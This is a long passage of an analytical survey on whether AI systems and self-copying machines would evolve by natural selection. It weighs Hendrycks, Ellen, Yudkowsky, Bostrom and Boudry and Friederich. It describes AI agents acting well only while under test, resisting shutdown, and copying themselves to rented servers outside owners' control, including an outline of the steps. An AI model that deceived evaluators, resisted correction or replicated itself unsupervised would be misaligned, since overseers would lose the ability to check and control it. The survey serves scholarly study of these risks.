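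Testing will not reliably remove such traits, because a flexible agent can behave well while it is under test. Software in Volkswagen's cars, for example, reduced emissions only during inspections. Hendrycks also does not expect the usual sources of cooperation in nature to protect people. Animals help relatives and partners who can return the favour, but AI systems would be more closely related to each other than to us, and might eventually need nothing we could offer.

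None of this follows from Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks's list of traits likely to spread begins with being useful to the user. Breaking rules unnoticed is an advantage only if the gains exceed the losses from occasionally getting caught, and customers may prefer an agent because it is honest. Hendrycks also concedes that selfishness in this technical sense need not involve seeking power or self-preservation. An agent might spread its information better by giving resources to its offspring, or even by sacrificing itself for them.

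Boudry and Friederich object that people choose which systems to copy, much as breeders do. Hendrycks anticipated this objection and argued that developers have less choice than they appear to. A company that rejects a profitable but risky design may lose its market to one that accepts it, so both end up selecting for whatever keeps them competitive. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

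That answer depends on rivalry between developers. Despite the talk of inevitability, Hendrycks believes that people can escape Darwinian logic if they stop competing, and he ends the paper by urging companies and nations to cooperate on an unprecedented scale "to extinguish competitive pressures".

### Ellen and Landry on changes that nobody corrects

In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Remmelt Ellen argues that removing the competition between AI systems would not stop selection, because an advanced AI would contain its own population of competing components. Ellen credits the argument to the systems theorist Forrest Landry. An AI that maintains itself without human help has to keep producing new parts and learning new code, because its chips, machines and programs wear out or become obsolete. These components are the replicators, and the AI as a whole is their environment.

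The argument has three steps:

1. No system can detect and correct all the effects that its components have on their surroundings. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, an outline of the same argument, attributes this to limits on how fully any system can sense, model and evaluate the world.
2. Some of the uncorrected effects help to maintain or reproduce the components that caused them, so those components become more common.
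3. Over time the machinery changes its environment to suit its own needs, which differ from ours. Melting silicon takes more than 1,400 °C, for example, while people need something near room temperature throughout their lives.

Ellen concludes that such an AI would necessarily cause human extinction, whatever goals it started with. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

Ellen adds that error correction can make the problem worse, because it removes the harmful variants it can detect and leaves the others to spread. Suppose inspectors can recognise the fault in 990 of 1,000 faulty components. If each inspection removes nine tenths of the recognisable faults, 99 of these remain after the first inspection and about ten after the second. The ten unrecognisable faults then make up about half of all remaining faults, up from 1 per cent.

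But there are still only ten of them, and to take over the machinery they would also have to be copied more often than sound components. Many undetected changes would do nothing, and others would damage the component that carried them. Even a fault that increased copying by 1 per cent would usually disappear by chance while it was rare. No finite system can model everything, so the first step may well be correct, but the undetected changes need not be heritable, advantageous and frequent enough to accumulate.

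One critic replied to Ellen that an AI could protect its software without predicting its effects on the world. Many copies could compare their entire code and shut down any copy that differed. Ellen answered that methods for catching a flipped bit do not extend to vaguer failures, such as a neural network's false beliefs or unforeseen interactions between factories. This answer is stronger for a system that keeps learning, because it has no fixed correct version to be compared with.

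In a discussion of *The control problem*, another of Ellen's essays, a second critic asked why people could not build the machines to leave Earth alone. The critic pointed out that societies can resist a temptation for generations, as Hindus in India do by not eating cows. Ellen replied that a population of components does not decide things as a unit. Some might leave for space, but others would stay because leaving took a lot of resources, and those that stayed would be enough to end civilisation.

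This reply assumes that nothing coordinates the components, which is the point in dispute. If an AI could impose one decision on all its parts, it would have the kind of unified control that Hanson accepts as an exception. The critic thought Ellen had shown a practical difficulty rather than a logical impossibility. Ellen answered that a practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That is true, but it gives up the claim that no possible system could escape selection.

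### Selection on the choice of edits

Comparing copies catches unintended changes, but it does not block deliberate ones, because an agent that rewrites itself checks later copies against the new version. On this view, selection acts even on an agent's choice of edits, because edits that result in more copies become more common, whatever the agent's reasons for making them.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 agents, each agent revises its own code once a round and is then copied. In 990 of them, the revisions don't affect the number of copies. The other ten try to cut their running costs because they want to save their owners money. Each round's savings lead the owners to make 1 per cent more copies than they otherwise would, and the savings carry over to later rounds, so their advantage grows each round. If a random cull keeps the population at 1,000, the cost-cutting agents on average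 make up half of it after 30 rounds and 99 per cent after 43. With a fixed advantage of 1 per cent, they would need about 460 rounds to reach half.

None of these agents wanted to multiply. In the Price equation, the trait is the habit of choosing edits that use fewer resources, and it covaries with the number of copies whatever the motive.

The conclusion follows mathematically if the way agents choose their edits meets the same conditions as any other trait. Inheritance is the least certain of these conditions, because agents that can rewrite anything can also change how they choose. An agent that favors using fewer resources might decide in the next round that it cares more about accuracy. Agents that foresaw the trend might also agree to reject any edit that increased their numbers. But if even one lineage kept refusing to join the agreement, it would gain on all the others, as the lone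 colony did on the monument builders.

Hendrycks extends this reasoning with an idea called *fitness convergence*. AI systems able to edit their own code could also edit their values, and some might come to value their own propagation directly. Systems that valued anything else would be at a disadvantage, and competition would eventually eliminate every other value. This conclusion holds only if other values always reduce copying by enough to matter. An agent that cared about art could copy itself as fast as its rivals during the competition and make art afterwards. Even on Hanson's frontier, colonists can stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of their resources to something else.

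*Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a forum essay published in March by a writer using the name eggsyntax, describes a more concrete case. It concerns agents such as those made with OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model work on long tasks by itself. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, describe an agent's personality and aims and distinguish it from other agents. A large language model can take up a terabyte, which makes it hard to steal and run elsewhere, but the agent doesn't need to copy the model because it pays to use it over the internet. To reproduce, it only has to rent a server, install OpenClaw, copy its files across and start the new agent. The essay is about agents that do this with nobody in control, though an owner might also ask for it.

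Eggsyntax expects two kinds of optimisation to operate on such agents at once. Each agent solves problems as they arise, for instance by finding a new host when a company closes its account, while the agents that spread most successfully become more common. A mutation is any change to the files that define an agent, including a note that the agent adds to its own history. If an agent writes down a method of earning money that worked, its copies start with that knowledge. Intelligent redesign then supplies the variants, and selection determines which become common. The agents could also combine files from different lineages, so a useful note might spread without the agent that wrote it making more copies of itself.

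Eggsyntax calls fitness "tautological" in this setting, because the agents that succeed are simply the ones that spread. They might spread because they plan well, are more inclined to copy themselves, or are good at raising money. *Personality Self-Replicators* compares the likely harm from their scams, spam and wasted computing power to that of computer viruses, and rates it well below the threat from an AI that could copy its entire model.

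These agents would meet the conditions for selection more clearly than Ellen's components do. Computers copy text files almost perfectly, and the files can differ in ways that affect how an agent behaves. Servers and language models usually cost money, so an agent that cannot pay will eventually stop running and free up resources for others. It is less clear how much the files contribute to an agent's success. Agents that use the same model share most of their abilities, and eggsyntax expects the model to limit what evolution among them can achieve. If differences between files have little effect on how often they are copied, selection among them will be slow.

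Sharing a model also allows change without selection. When a provider updates the model, every agent that uses it changes at once, which is transformational change in Levins and Lewontin's sense. A provider could use such an update to make its model refuse to run these agents. But the agents can switch to other models, including open ones that no provider controls, and only those whose files led them to switch would be left to multiply.

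## The view that designed replicators can stop evolving

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky replies to Metzger by asking how much selection pressure nanodevices would face. Selection can occur but be too weak or too brief to produce anything, so a designer only has to keep it weak or brief, not abolish it. Other writers have since made a related case for agents that rewrite themselves, arguing that such agents would keep their goals constant whatever else they changed.

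### Yudkowsky's conditions

Yudkowsky lists seven properties that together produce enough cumulative selection to build complex adaptations:

1. There are entities that replicate.
2. Their characteristics vary substantially.
3. The number of copies they leave varies substantially.
4. The characteristics stay correlated with the number of copies.
5. Copies inherit the characteristics with high fidelity over many generations.
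6. New individuals frequently make up a significant fraction of the breeding population.
7. All of this continues through many rounds.

Lewontin's conditions require differences and some inheritance, without specifying how much. Yudkowsky requires more because a complex adaptation needs many improvements in sequence. If each generation keeps only half of what made its parents distinctive, a sixteenth is left after four generations, and earlier selection has almost no effect. DNA is copied far more accurately, with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. A gene with a 3 per cent advantage can therefore last the 768 generations it needs to spread, and a second gene that depends on it can then spread too. This number matches a standard approximation, $2\ln N/s$, for a population *N* of 100,000 and an advantage *s* of 0.03.

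A summary of the essay reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* adds a requirement missing from the list: "continuing sources of new variation."

Metzger had already rejected an earlier version of the list, answering it item by item in Metzger (2004), *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, a message to a mailing list. Yudkowsky had required frequent death, to free up resources. Metzger replied that many single-celled species have no fixed lifespan and still evolve. But a bacterium that does not age can still starve or get eaten, and those deaths make room for others. Yudkowsky had also required many generations, and Metzger pointed to Russian experiments that domesticated wild animals within about a dozen. The breeders in those experiments chose the parents themselves, so the results show how fast strong selection works but provide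 little evidence about weak selection.

Metzger's case was stronger on variation. He argued that a little variation is enough at the start, because more will arise with time, and that even different experiences could give some entities an advantage over others that began the same.

In his answer on fitness, Metzger agreed that a correlation between heritable traits and fitness is crucial for organisms with DNA, but thought it would matter less in future, when entities would design their descendants. He conceded more than he seems to have intended, because without that correlation the selection term in the Price equation is zero. Any remaining change belongs to the transmission term, so it comes from the designers rather than from selection.

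### Covariance and correlation

Yudkowsky's main mathematical point is that selection depends on the covariance between a trait and fitness, and that a strong correlation does not guarantee a large covariance. The two are related by

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = \rho\,\sigma_w\,\sigma_z,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and the two $\sigma$s are the standard deviations of fitness and of the trait, which measure how widely each one varies. The correlation shows how well the trait predicts fitness, but not how much fitness there is to gain.

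If half a population is type A and half is type B, and every A leaves exactly 1.1 copies while every B leaves one, the correlation between type and fitness is 1, and A's share rises by 0.024 in one round. If A's advantage is one part in a hundred million, the correlation is still 1, but A's share rises by only 0.0000000025.

Yudkowsky concludes that designers who keep the variation in a device's characteristics very small will also remove most of the selection. This follows only if small differences in characteristics have small effects on copying. Gardner writes the selection term as the slope of copying rate against a characteristic, multiplied by the variance in that characteristic, so a steep enough slope can make up for a small variance. A designer therefore has to control differences in copying rate as well as differences in characteristics.

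Metzger thought that even slight advantages would add up, through what he called the "compound interest effect". That is correct if the process runs long enough, so the answer depends partly on how many generations there would be.

### Encrypted instructions

The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology research, suggested a way to prevent heritable variation. As Yudkowsky describes the proposal, each nanodevice would carry building instructions encrypted with a cipher that completely scrambles the output if a single bit changes.

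A flipped bit in unencrypted instructions might lengthen one strut and change nothing else. Most such changes would do harm, but occasionally one would help, and the device's descendants would inherit it. If designers encrypt the instructions with a cipher that mixes the entire message, the same flip turns the whole text into gibberish, which would almost certainly not describe a working replicator. Other ciphers would not be enough, because some pass a flipped bit straight through to the output and others garble only a short block.

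Copying errors would still happen, but no mutant could reproduce, so the design would never compete with its own faulty copies. Each device would also pass on a digital copy of the original instructions, so a misplaced atom in a parent's body would not normally reappear in its descendants.

One reader of the essay asked whether a checksum would do the same job as encryption with less computing. A checksum is a short number calculated from the instructions, which a device could recalculate each time it copied them to detect changes. Another reader suggested that a device whose checking routine breaks might go on working and pass on its mutations, whereas a device whose decryption routine breaks cannot read its instructions at all.

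Even without encryption, machines may be hard to improve by accident. Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* summarises nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler's distinction between organic and mechanical designs. Organic systems tolerate small changes made one at a time. Mechanical ones need several coordinated changes, as when a larger gear requires a new spacing between the axles, and natural variation is very unlikely to supply them all at once. The commentary adds that evolution happens in the genome, not in the body, so it depends on whether small changes to the instructions lead to other workable designs. A rigid machine built from flexible instructions might therefore evolve quite well. Encryption prevents this by leaving no workable design one bit away from another.

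Tim Tyler, who commented on the essay, doubted that people would keep making devices this way. An encrypted device has to keep decrypting its instructions, and its lineage cannot adapt to pathogens or a changing environment. Tyler expected these handicaps to lead eventually to nanodevices that evolve. Someone replied that fragile designs offer a fresh start, without the arms race that makes living things devote so many resources to not getting killed.

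Tyler objects that a rival's unencrypted devices could outbreed an encrypted lineage, even if encryption prevents that lineage from producing better versions of itself. The handicap from decryption might take a long time to matter, though. If decryption makes copying 1 per cent slower, and unencrypted devices start as one in a million, they need about 2,000 generations to make up half the population.

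### Inherited assembly errors

Yudkowsky accepts that offspring could still inherit faults in one way despite encryption. A robot arm might fail to grab a carbon atom that belongs in the new arm it is building, so that the new arm fails in the same way even though the instructions are intact. Yudkowsky calls such faults "prions", after the misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold.

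He doubts that prions would cause much selection. Suppose a normal device copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a device with a helpful prion does so every 999.99999 seconds because it needs one atom fewer. Devices with the prion would then take 100 million generations to double in number relative to normal devices.

But 100 million generations of 1,000 seconds each last only about 3,200 years. If devices kept dying and being replaced at that pace, a prion that began in 1 per cent of them would reach half the population in about 21,000 years. Its advantage would have compounded as Metzger describes, so Yudkowsky needs a further argument that the generations will run out.

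That argument is about resources. The Earth contains roughly 10<sup>50</sup> atoms. Devices made of a billion atoms each, doubling every 1,000 seconds, would use them all in about 137 doublings, or 38 hours. In that time the prion would increase by about one part in a million relative to its rivals. Even an advantage of 3 per cent a generation would multiply a variant's numbers relative to the rest by only about 57, so a late mutant would still be very rare.

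After that, copying would almost stop. Yudkowsky notes that diamond is more stable than protein, so the devices would need to rebuild themselves only after something like an asteroid strike. He measures generations by the fraction of the population that is new, so replacing a thousandth of the devices counts as a thousandth of a generation. By that measure, less than one generation might pass between when the devices consume the Earth and when the Sun dies. Selection would end because almost no devices would be replaced, just as it ends among stored files when nobody deletes any.

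This argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the prion's advantage is tiny, which Yudkowsky stipulates. A fault that halved the copying time would take over well within 137 doublings if it appeared early. The second is that devices don't interfere with each other. If some could dismantle others for parts, devices would keep replacing one another after the raw material ran out. This is close to what Metzger expected when he wrote that less prepared entities would go on dying when they met better prepared ones. A reader of the essay was more worried about the software running on the devices, which could copy itself quickly and accurately through many rounds. Software can overwrite other software, so it doesn't need new atoms to keep copying itself.

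### When one mutation is enough

Bostrom wrote the comment about self-copying machines with a separate circuit that shuts off copying. He agreed that Yudkowsky's conditions may be necessary for complex structures to evolve, and gave the broken circuit and Hanson's colonists as examples of selection mattering without creating such structures.

The covariance is small when a broken circuit first appears, but only because machines with broken circuits are still rare. Suppose a million machines have stopped copying themselves, except for one whose circuit is broken and whose line doubles every round. The share of machines with a broken circuit rises by about one in a million in the first round, yet they are the majority after 20 rounds.

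Bostrom's example assumes a mutation in a machine's code, which the Foresight Institute's encryption should prevent from spreading. Encryption would be less help against a prion that caused each device to leave the brake circuit out of the next one. An assembly error might omit a part in this way, and losing the brake could increase copying far more than saving one atom would. For devices like these, a designer would have to make copying impossible without the brake, perhaps by using the same part for both copying and braking.

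Another commenter conceded that Yudkowsky's argument made some of their own earlier statements look "a bit too absolute", but added that it might still be extremely difficult to prevent the conditions for evolution from holding in the future.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

Encrypting an agent's code does not stop the agent from changing it if the agent has the key. Tyler mentioned that encrypted computer viruses are typically built to decrypt themselves and then mutate, and an agent able to rewrite itself could do the same. The reason to expect such an agent to stay the same is that it would want to keep its goal.

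The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an agent that redesigns itself will usually try to keep its goals, and Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent that wants to preserve books, for example, could build a successor that shares this goal or an equally capable one that enjoys burning books. It judges both by its present goal, so it builds the one that would preserve books. If *U* measures how well the agent's goal is met, the agent picks the successor with the highest expected *U*, which will usually be one that tries to increase *U*.

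If this is right, an agent that modifies itself would keep what it cares about most, however drastic the edits were. It would reject harmful changes to its goal in advance, so selection would not be needed to remove them. The same reasoning counts against Hendrycks's fitness convergence, in which AI systems able to edit their values come to value their own propagation. An agent that wants to preserve books has no reason to make a successor that wants only to multiply, unless multiplying is the best way to preserve books.

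Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. An agent might change its goal to influence others, for example by becoming vengeful to deter attacks. It might also drop parts of a goal that take up too much memory and concern situations that almost never arise. Some agents might have preferences about what their goals should be.

A further exception arises when capability and faithfulness conflict. Suppose the only available upgrade works 20 per cent faster but puts 90 per cent of its effort into the agent's goal. It would achieve 8 per cent more of that goal than an exact copy, so the agent has reason to build it. If each successor made the same trade-off with its own goal, the original goal would get about 35 per cent of the effort after ten generations. Competition would strengthen the reason to build such upgrades, because an agent that refused might lose everything to a faster rival.

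The argument also applies only to agents that care about the future and foresee what their edits will do. A system that carries out one instruction at a time and has no preferences about what later systems do has no such reason to protect anything. An agent that wants a faithful successor still has to make sure it is building one.

### The successor-trust problem

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined that task in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They imagined an agent that takes an action only after proving, in a formal theory *T*, that the action will achieve its goal. *T* is a set of axioms and rules that includes arithmetic. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory.

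The agent cannot check every future action of its successor, because a successor worth building will think of actions that the agent cannot foresee. It needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if *T* proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will achieve the goal.

The trouble is in step 2. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a theory of this kind can establish "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. Writing $\Box_T\varphi$ for "*T* proves $\varphi$", the theorem is

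$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box_T\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

If *T* could prove step 2 for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. A consistent theory cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, even when that is the case. The agent may therefore be unable to approve a perfectly reliable successor.

A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is reliable, so the agent could approve a successor that reasons from fewer assumptions. That successor could then only approve one that is weaker still. If the first agent's theory is 100 levels above the weakest, the chain ends after about 100 successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that could approve successors like themselves indefinitely. They found technical ways around Löb's theorem in their simplified setting, but left open how an agent that reasons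 with probabilities should make decisions.

An agent can also trust its successor too much. Fallenstein and Soares describe the procrastination paradox in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014). An agent must make sure that someone eventually presses a button. It reasons that its successor will make sure of this, so it need not press the button now. Each successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it. A workable rule has to permit safe redesigns but prevent this endless deferral.

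Later work made progress by no longer requiring certainty. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Roughly, if the procedure learns that its future estimate for a statement will be above 90 per cent, its present estimate will be about that high too. It can therefore rely on its later, better-informed estimates without proving that they will always be right. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and the procedure needs far too much computing for practical use. The guarantee also covers beliefs but not goals, so a successor can have accurate beliefs and still pursue the wrong goal.

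Engineers avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem by not requiring proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after an older proposal for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving the change beneficial, but it accepts new versions based on tests. Tests can miss changes, especially changes to a goal that do not affect the test score. If each redesign has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the goal, a lineage has about a 37 per cent chance of still having it after 1,000 redesigns. An agent that required proof might avoid this drift by rejecting nearly every redesign, and then fall behind agents with lower standards.

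The successor-trust problem therefore shows that wanting to preserve a goal is not enough to guarantee that successors will keep it. Nobody has yet found a practical way to guarantee this, but the problem does not show that goals must drift.

### Constant goals and changing designs

Even if an agent preserved its goal perfectly, most of the agent could still vary. Suppose 1,000 agents all want to prove theorems, and that goal never changes. Half of them discover a way to run on fewer resources and leave 1.1 copies each, while the others leave one. The more efficient design's share rises from 50 to about 52 per cent in one round. The average goal doesn't change, because the agents' goals don't vary and selection has no differences to act on. The Price equation therefore shows selection if *z* stands for the design, but not if it stands for the goal.

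Bostrom suggests in *The Superintelligent Will* that advanced software agents might be easier to tell apart by their final goals than by their bodies or abilities, since they could swap memories, download skills and rebuild their own minds. For them, survival might mostly mean that their goal survives. Agents in such a lineage could welcome selection on their design, because a design that runs faster or uses fewer resources would usually serve the goal better.

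Agents with identical designs can also be in conflict. Two exact copies of an agent that wants money for itself are rivals, because each wants the money to go to a different agent. One may even destroy the other, but they have no heritable difference for selection to favour.

A fixed design does not ensure fixed behaviour either. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* argues that the code of a fully autonomous AI cannot determine in advance how the AI will function, because the AI keeps exchanging inputs and outputs with a noisy world. But differences that come only from the surroundings are not heritable. For example, a program that runs slowly because its computer is overheating does not pass that slowness to its copies. Differences become heritable when an agent stores its experiences in a form that its copies receive. Metzger's remark about different experiences is strongest for such agents,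 and encrypting their original code would not prevent heritable differences unless their memories were also kept the same.

Goal preservation can aid selection when lineages start with different goals. Faithful copying prevents new differences from arising, but it also preserves the old ones, and Yudkowsky himself lists high-fidelity inheritance as a condition for cumulative selection. Suppose one lineage wants to fill the universe with copies of itself and another wants to study a single planet. Less faithful copying might reduce the difference between their goals. If both keep their goals perfectly, the transmission term for goals is zero, and nothing offsets the advantage of the lineage that spreads.

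Preserving goals can therefore stop evolution within a lineage without stopping selection between lineages. Selection between lineages would stop only if they shared a goal from the start, agreed on limits, or answered to a singleton. Bostrom proposes a remedy of the last kind in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He argues that under certain conditions, only globally coordinated control that changes which forms of life are fittest could prevent evolution from eliminating everything we care about.

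## The view that selection continues but people can steer it

Boudry and Friederich argue that people can direct selection without abolishing it or setting up a world authority. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), they accept that the development of AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but those conditions don't specify who or what decides which variants get copied. As long as people decide, they can favour obedience over selfishness, as many dog breeders have. Following Godfrey-Smith, Boudry and Friederich treat natural selection as a matter of degree.

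### Darwinian spaces

In the 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith defines a Darwinian population as a collection of things with the capacity to evolve by natural selection. Such populations range from paradigm cases, in which selection can build new and useful structures, to marginal ones, in which it does very little. A *Darwinian space* is a map of that range, in which each dimension is a property that populations have to a greater or lesser degree and each population is a point.

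| Dimension | What it measures | Paradigm cases |
|---|---|---|
| Copying fidelity | How reliably offspring keep their parents' traits | High but not perfect |
| Supply of variation | How many new heritable differences arise | Abundant |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | Whether similar designs have similar fitness | Fairly smooth |
| Dependence on intrinsic features | How far success in reproducing comes from a member's own characteristics, not from luck or location | High |
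| Reproductive specialisation | Whether only certain parts, such as egg and sperm cells, can found the next generation | High |
| Reproductive competition | How far one member's success reduces another's | Strong |

The Foresight Institute's encrypted nanodevices would have about the roughest fitness landscape possible, since any one-bit change to their instructions would be fatal. In the drift example, a fire destroyed one of two servers, and the surviving program's success depended on its location rather than any intrinsic feature. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's claim that reproductive competition is a core attribute of paradigm Darwinian populations. This claim is compatible with Lewontin's point that selection can occur without scarcity, because a population without competition can still be a marginal case.

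Boudry and Friederich consider most computer viruses marginal cases because they multiply without any source of mutations. The cells of a human body are another intermediate case. They vary, pass on their features when they divide, and sometimes divide faster because of those features. They therefore meet the minimal conditions for a Darwinian population, but *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* cites the view that they are not a paradigm one.

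Two further dimensions matter especially for AI. The first is how traits are passed on. In vertical transmission, offspring inherit only from their parents, so lineages form a branching tree. In horizontal transmission, traits pass between contemporaries, as when a company borrows a competitor's idea or builds on its open-source code. Boudry and Friederich expect so much borrowing among AI systems that their lineages will intermix and natural selection will weaken.

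Borrowing can also speed up adaptation. Bacteria often acquire antibiotic resistance by taking up genes that evolved in other lineages, so the right mutation doesn't have to arise in their own. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how an AI could similarly work out what it needs to replicate, then find code that provides it. A population that borrows can therefore adapt faster even though it is a less typical case of Darwinian evolution. Its position on the map reflects how closely it resembles the standard biological examples and is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

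The second dimension, which Boudry and Friederich consider the most important, is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Agents can design the variants and choose which ones to keep. Aircraft designers do both. They use physics to predict the effects of many changes, and they discard the designs that fail. The choice of what to keep matters more, because it can push a population towards the chooser's aims even when the variants arise at random.

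### The domestication argument

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders who deliberately improve their animals. He then described people who change a breed unintentionally by keeping the animals they like best, and after that turned to selection in nature. The three cases differ in who or what selects, but Lewontin's conditions hold in all of them.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are at best partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems easily meet it. GPT-5 came from its developers' decisions about what to build and release, not from GPT-4 making slightly varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. Even when developers use an evolutionary algorithm to search for designs, they decide when to start it and what to do with the results.

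Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs either way, but they think the difference determines which traits win. So even if AI meets Lewontin's conditions, we can't infer how it will behave from the behaviour of wild animals. A wild animal that fights for food may leave more offspring, whereas the owners of a pet dog that attacks people may kill it or prevent it from breeding.

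The arithmetic of selection supports this argument up to a point. Suppose AI systems with a selfish trait would make 1.1 copies for every 1 made by systems without it, the same advantage type A had, but developers detect and discard some of the selfish systems. These losses lower the trait's effective fitness, just as copying errors lowered A's replacement rate. Developers would only have to discard a little over 9 per cent of the selfish systems in each round to make the trait decline. If the trait doubled the number of copies, they would have to discard more than half.

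Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Both would count as domesticated, because people would still control which ones reproduced. The argument shows that selection need not produce selfishness, but the traits it does produce depend on what the breeders choose.

Hendrycks answered that competition leaves developers little choice. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer while companies or countries competed. Airlines publicise their safety records and investigate every accident, because passengers avoid companies they think are dangerous. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, although critics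 expected it to become more dangerous as companies cut costs.

Both industries had strict regulation, and an airline cannot easily hide a crash. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, but a general-purpose AI could do harm in many ways that nobody has listed. They answer that a system with many uses will also face many tests, and see no reason why any of this should favour selfishness. That may be right, but customers and regulators can only penalise the faults they find, so a trait that makes a product more attractive but does hidden damage would face much less resistance than a tendency to crash.

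Boudry and Friederich's main concession is that AI systems could go feral, as domestic animals do when they regain control of their own reproduction. They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, with a source of variation, and competing for money and computing time, selection could produce systems that sought dominance and resisted being switched off. They also accept that this might happen by accident or because somebody arranged it.

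They add that unsupervised AI systems might still avoid blind selection by planning their own development. Human intelligence has already taken over part of evolution's role through breeding, medicine and lower birth rates, and they expect a greater intelligence to take over more. They suggest that superintelligent systems would be unlikely to submit to "a bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution".

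Steering works better for one system than for many. A breeder chooses among all the animals in a herd, whereas an AI that redesigns itself chooses only its own successors. If a thousand such systems compete, each may plan its lineage carefully, but none decides which lineages multiply. Hanson's colonists also planned ahead, and the fastest still took the frontier. To steer the whole population, the systems would need an agreement or a single authority.

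### The 2026 exchange

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may soon emerge from current technology.

Their distinction between breeder and ecosystem conditions closely matches the one between domesticated and feral populations. Their examples of breeding are methods that repeatedly vary a model's instructions, or whole models, and select among them using benchmarks that people have chosen. Their examples of ecosystems include Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody chose which programs survived in Tierra, and parasites evolved, followed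 by parasites of those parasites. But Tierra ran in a closed environment, so its programs could not spread to other computers.

*Evolvable AI* also criticises the domestication argument. Boudry responded in a commentary that the journal published in July, and the three researchers replied. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* is a longer version of the commentary that addresses their objections one at a time.

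#### Many breeders, many stages

Müller and colleagues object that domestication implies central control, which AI lacks. Once developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and alter the model. Hobbyists, customers and rival companies influence which versions spread, and the researchers think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

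Boudry answers that domestication rarely had a central plan. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the crops and breeds of medieval Europe, often without thinking about it. Having many different selectors might even make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish, since people who want different things select for different traits.

Different aims don't always cancel out, though. Suppose nine users in ten are indifferent to a trait, and the tenth makes twice as many copies of systems that have it as of those that don't. If every user starts with the same mix of systems, those with the trait are copied 1.1 times as often as the others, which is the same advantage type A had. The trait would spread even though most users never chose it. The historical examples show that many breeders can domesticate a species without a plan, but not that anyone can then stop a trait favoured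 by a minority from spreading.

A second objection, made by Müller and colleagues, is that selection after release can restore the selfish traits that earlier selection removed. A company may select its model for docility, but a social media platform may then favour versions that hold people's attention or get past filters, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacking computers.

Boudry agrees that this could do harm but attributes the harm to people. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and we can explain that without a theory of selfish cigarettes. Müller and colleagues asked who was controlling whom when people bred stronger cannabis. Boudry compares this to saying that poodles' genes manipulate us by making poodles fluffy. In his view, the idea of selfish replicators helps to explain an outcome only when no person is doing the selecting.

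Boudry's explanation of where the harm comes from is convincing, but the later stages are no less important. Criminals who breed a program to evade filters give it an ability that would also help it spread unsupervised. Breeding by people with bad intentions could therefore prepare a population to go feral. Boudry even expects that malicious people, or accidents, will eventually release self-replicating AI.

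#### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues' main objection is that farmers bred animals and plants for traits such as fur colour, milk taste or corn stalk size, which didn't affect the farmers' control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people have stayed in control of other species because their own cognitive ability is superior. A diagram from the April paper, reproduced in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, shows that human control stays intact as breeders change an animal's appearance but may weaken as an AI's benchmark scores rise.

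Boudry replies that ability does not create a wish to escape. Chess programs have far surpassed the best human players and are still as easy to control as ever. On this view, a drive for dominance has to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Neither comparison closely matches the AI systems in dispute. Many dogs are tame because breeders selected for tameness over generations, as well as for superficial traits. Breeders thereby improved their control over dogs, and developers might do the same with AI. A chess program's skill is useless against its owners. Boudry and Friederich themselves point out that such a program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it. They expect developers to build systems that do understand this, because such systems will be more powerful. The chess example provides little evidence about those systems.

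A replicator can also be dangerous without being intelligent or wanting anything. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. Müller and colleagues conclude that evolvable AI could become a threat well before it matched human intelligence. But rabies acquired its methods through a long history of unsupervised selection in animals, and the example doesn't show how much of that selection an AI would need before it became dangerous.

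#### Judging a system by its behaviour

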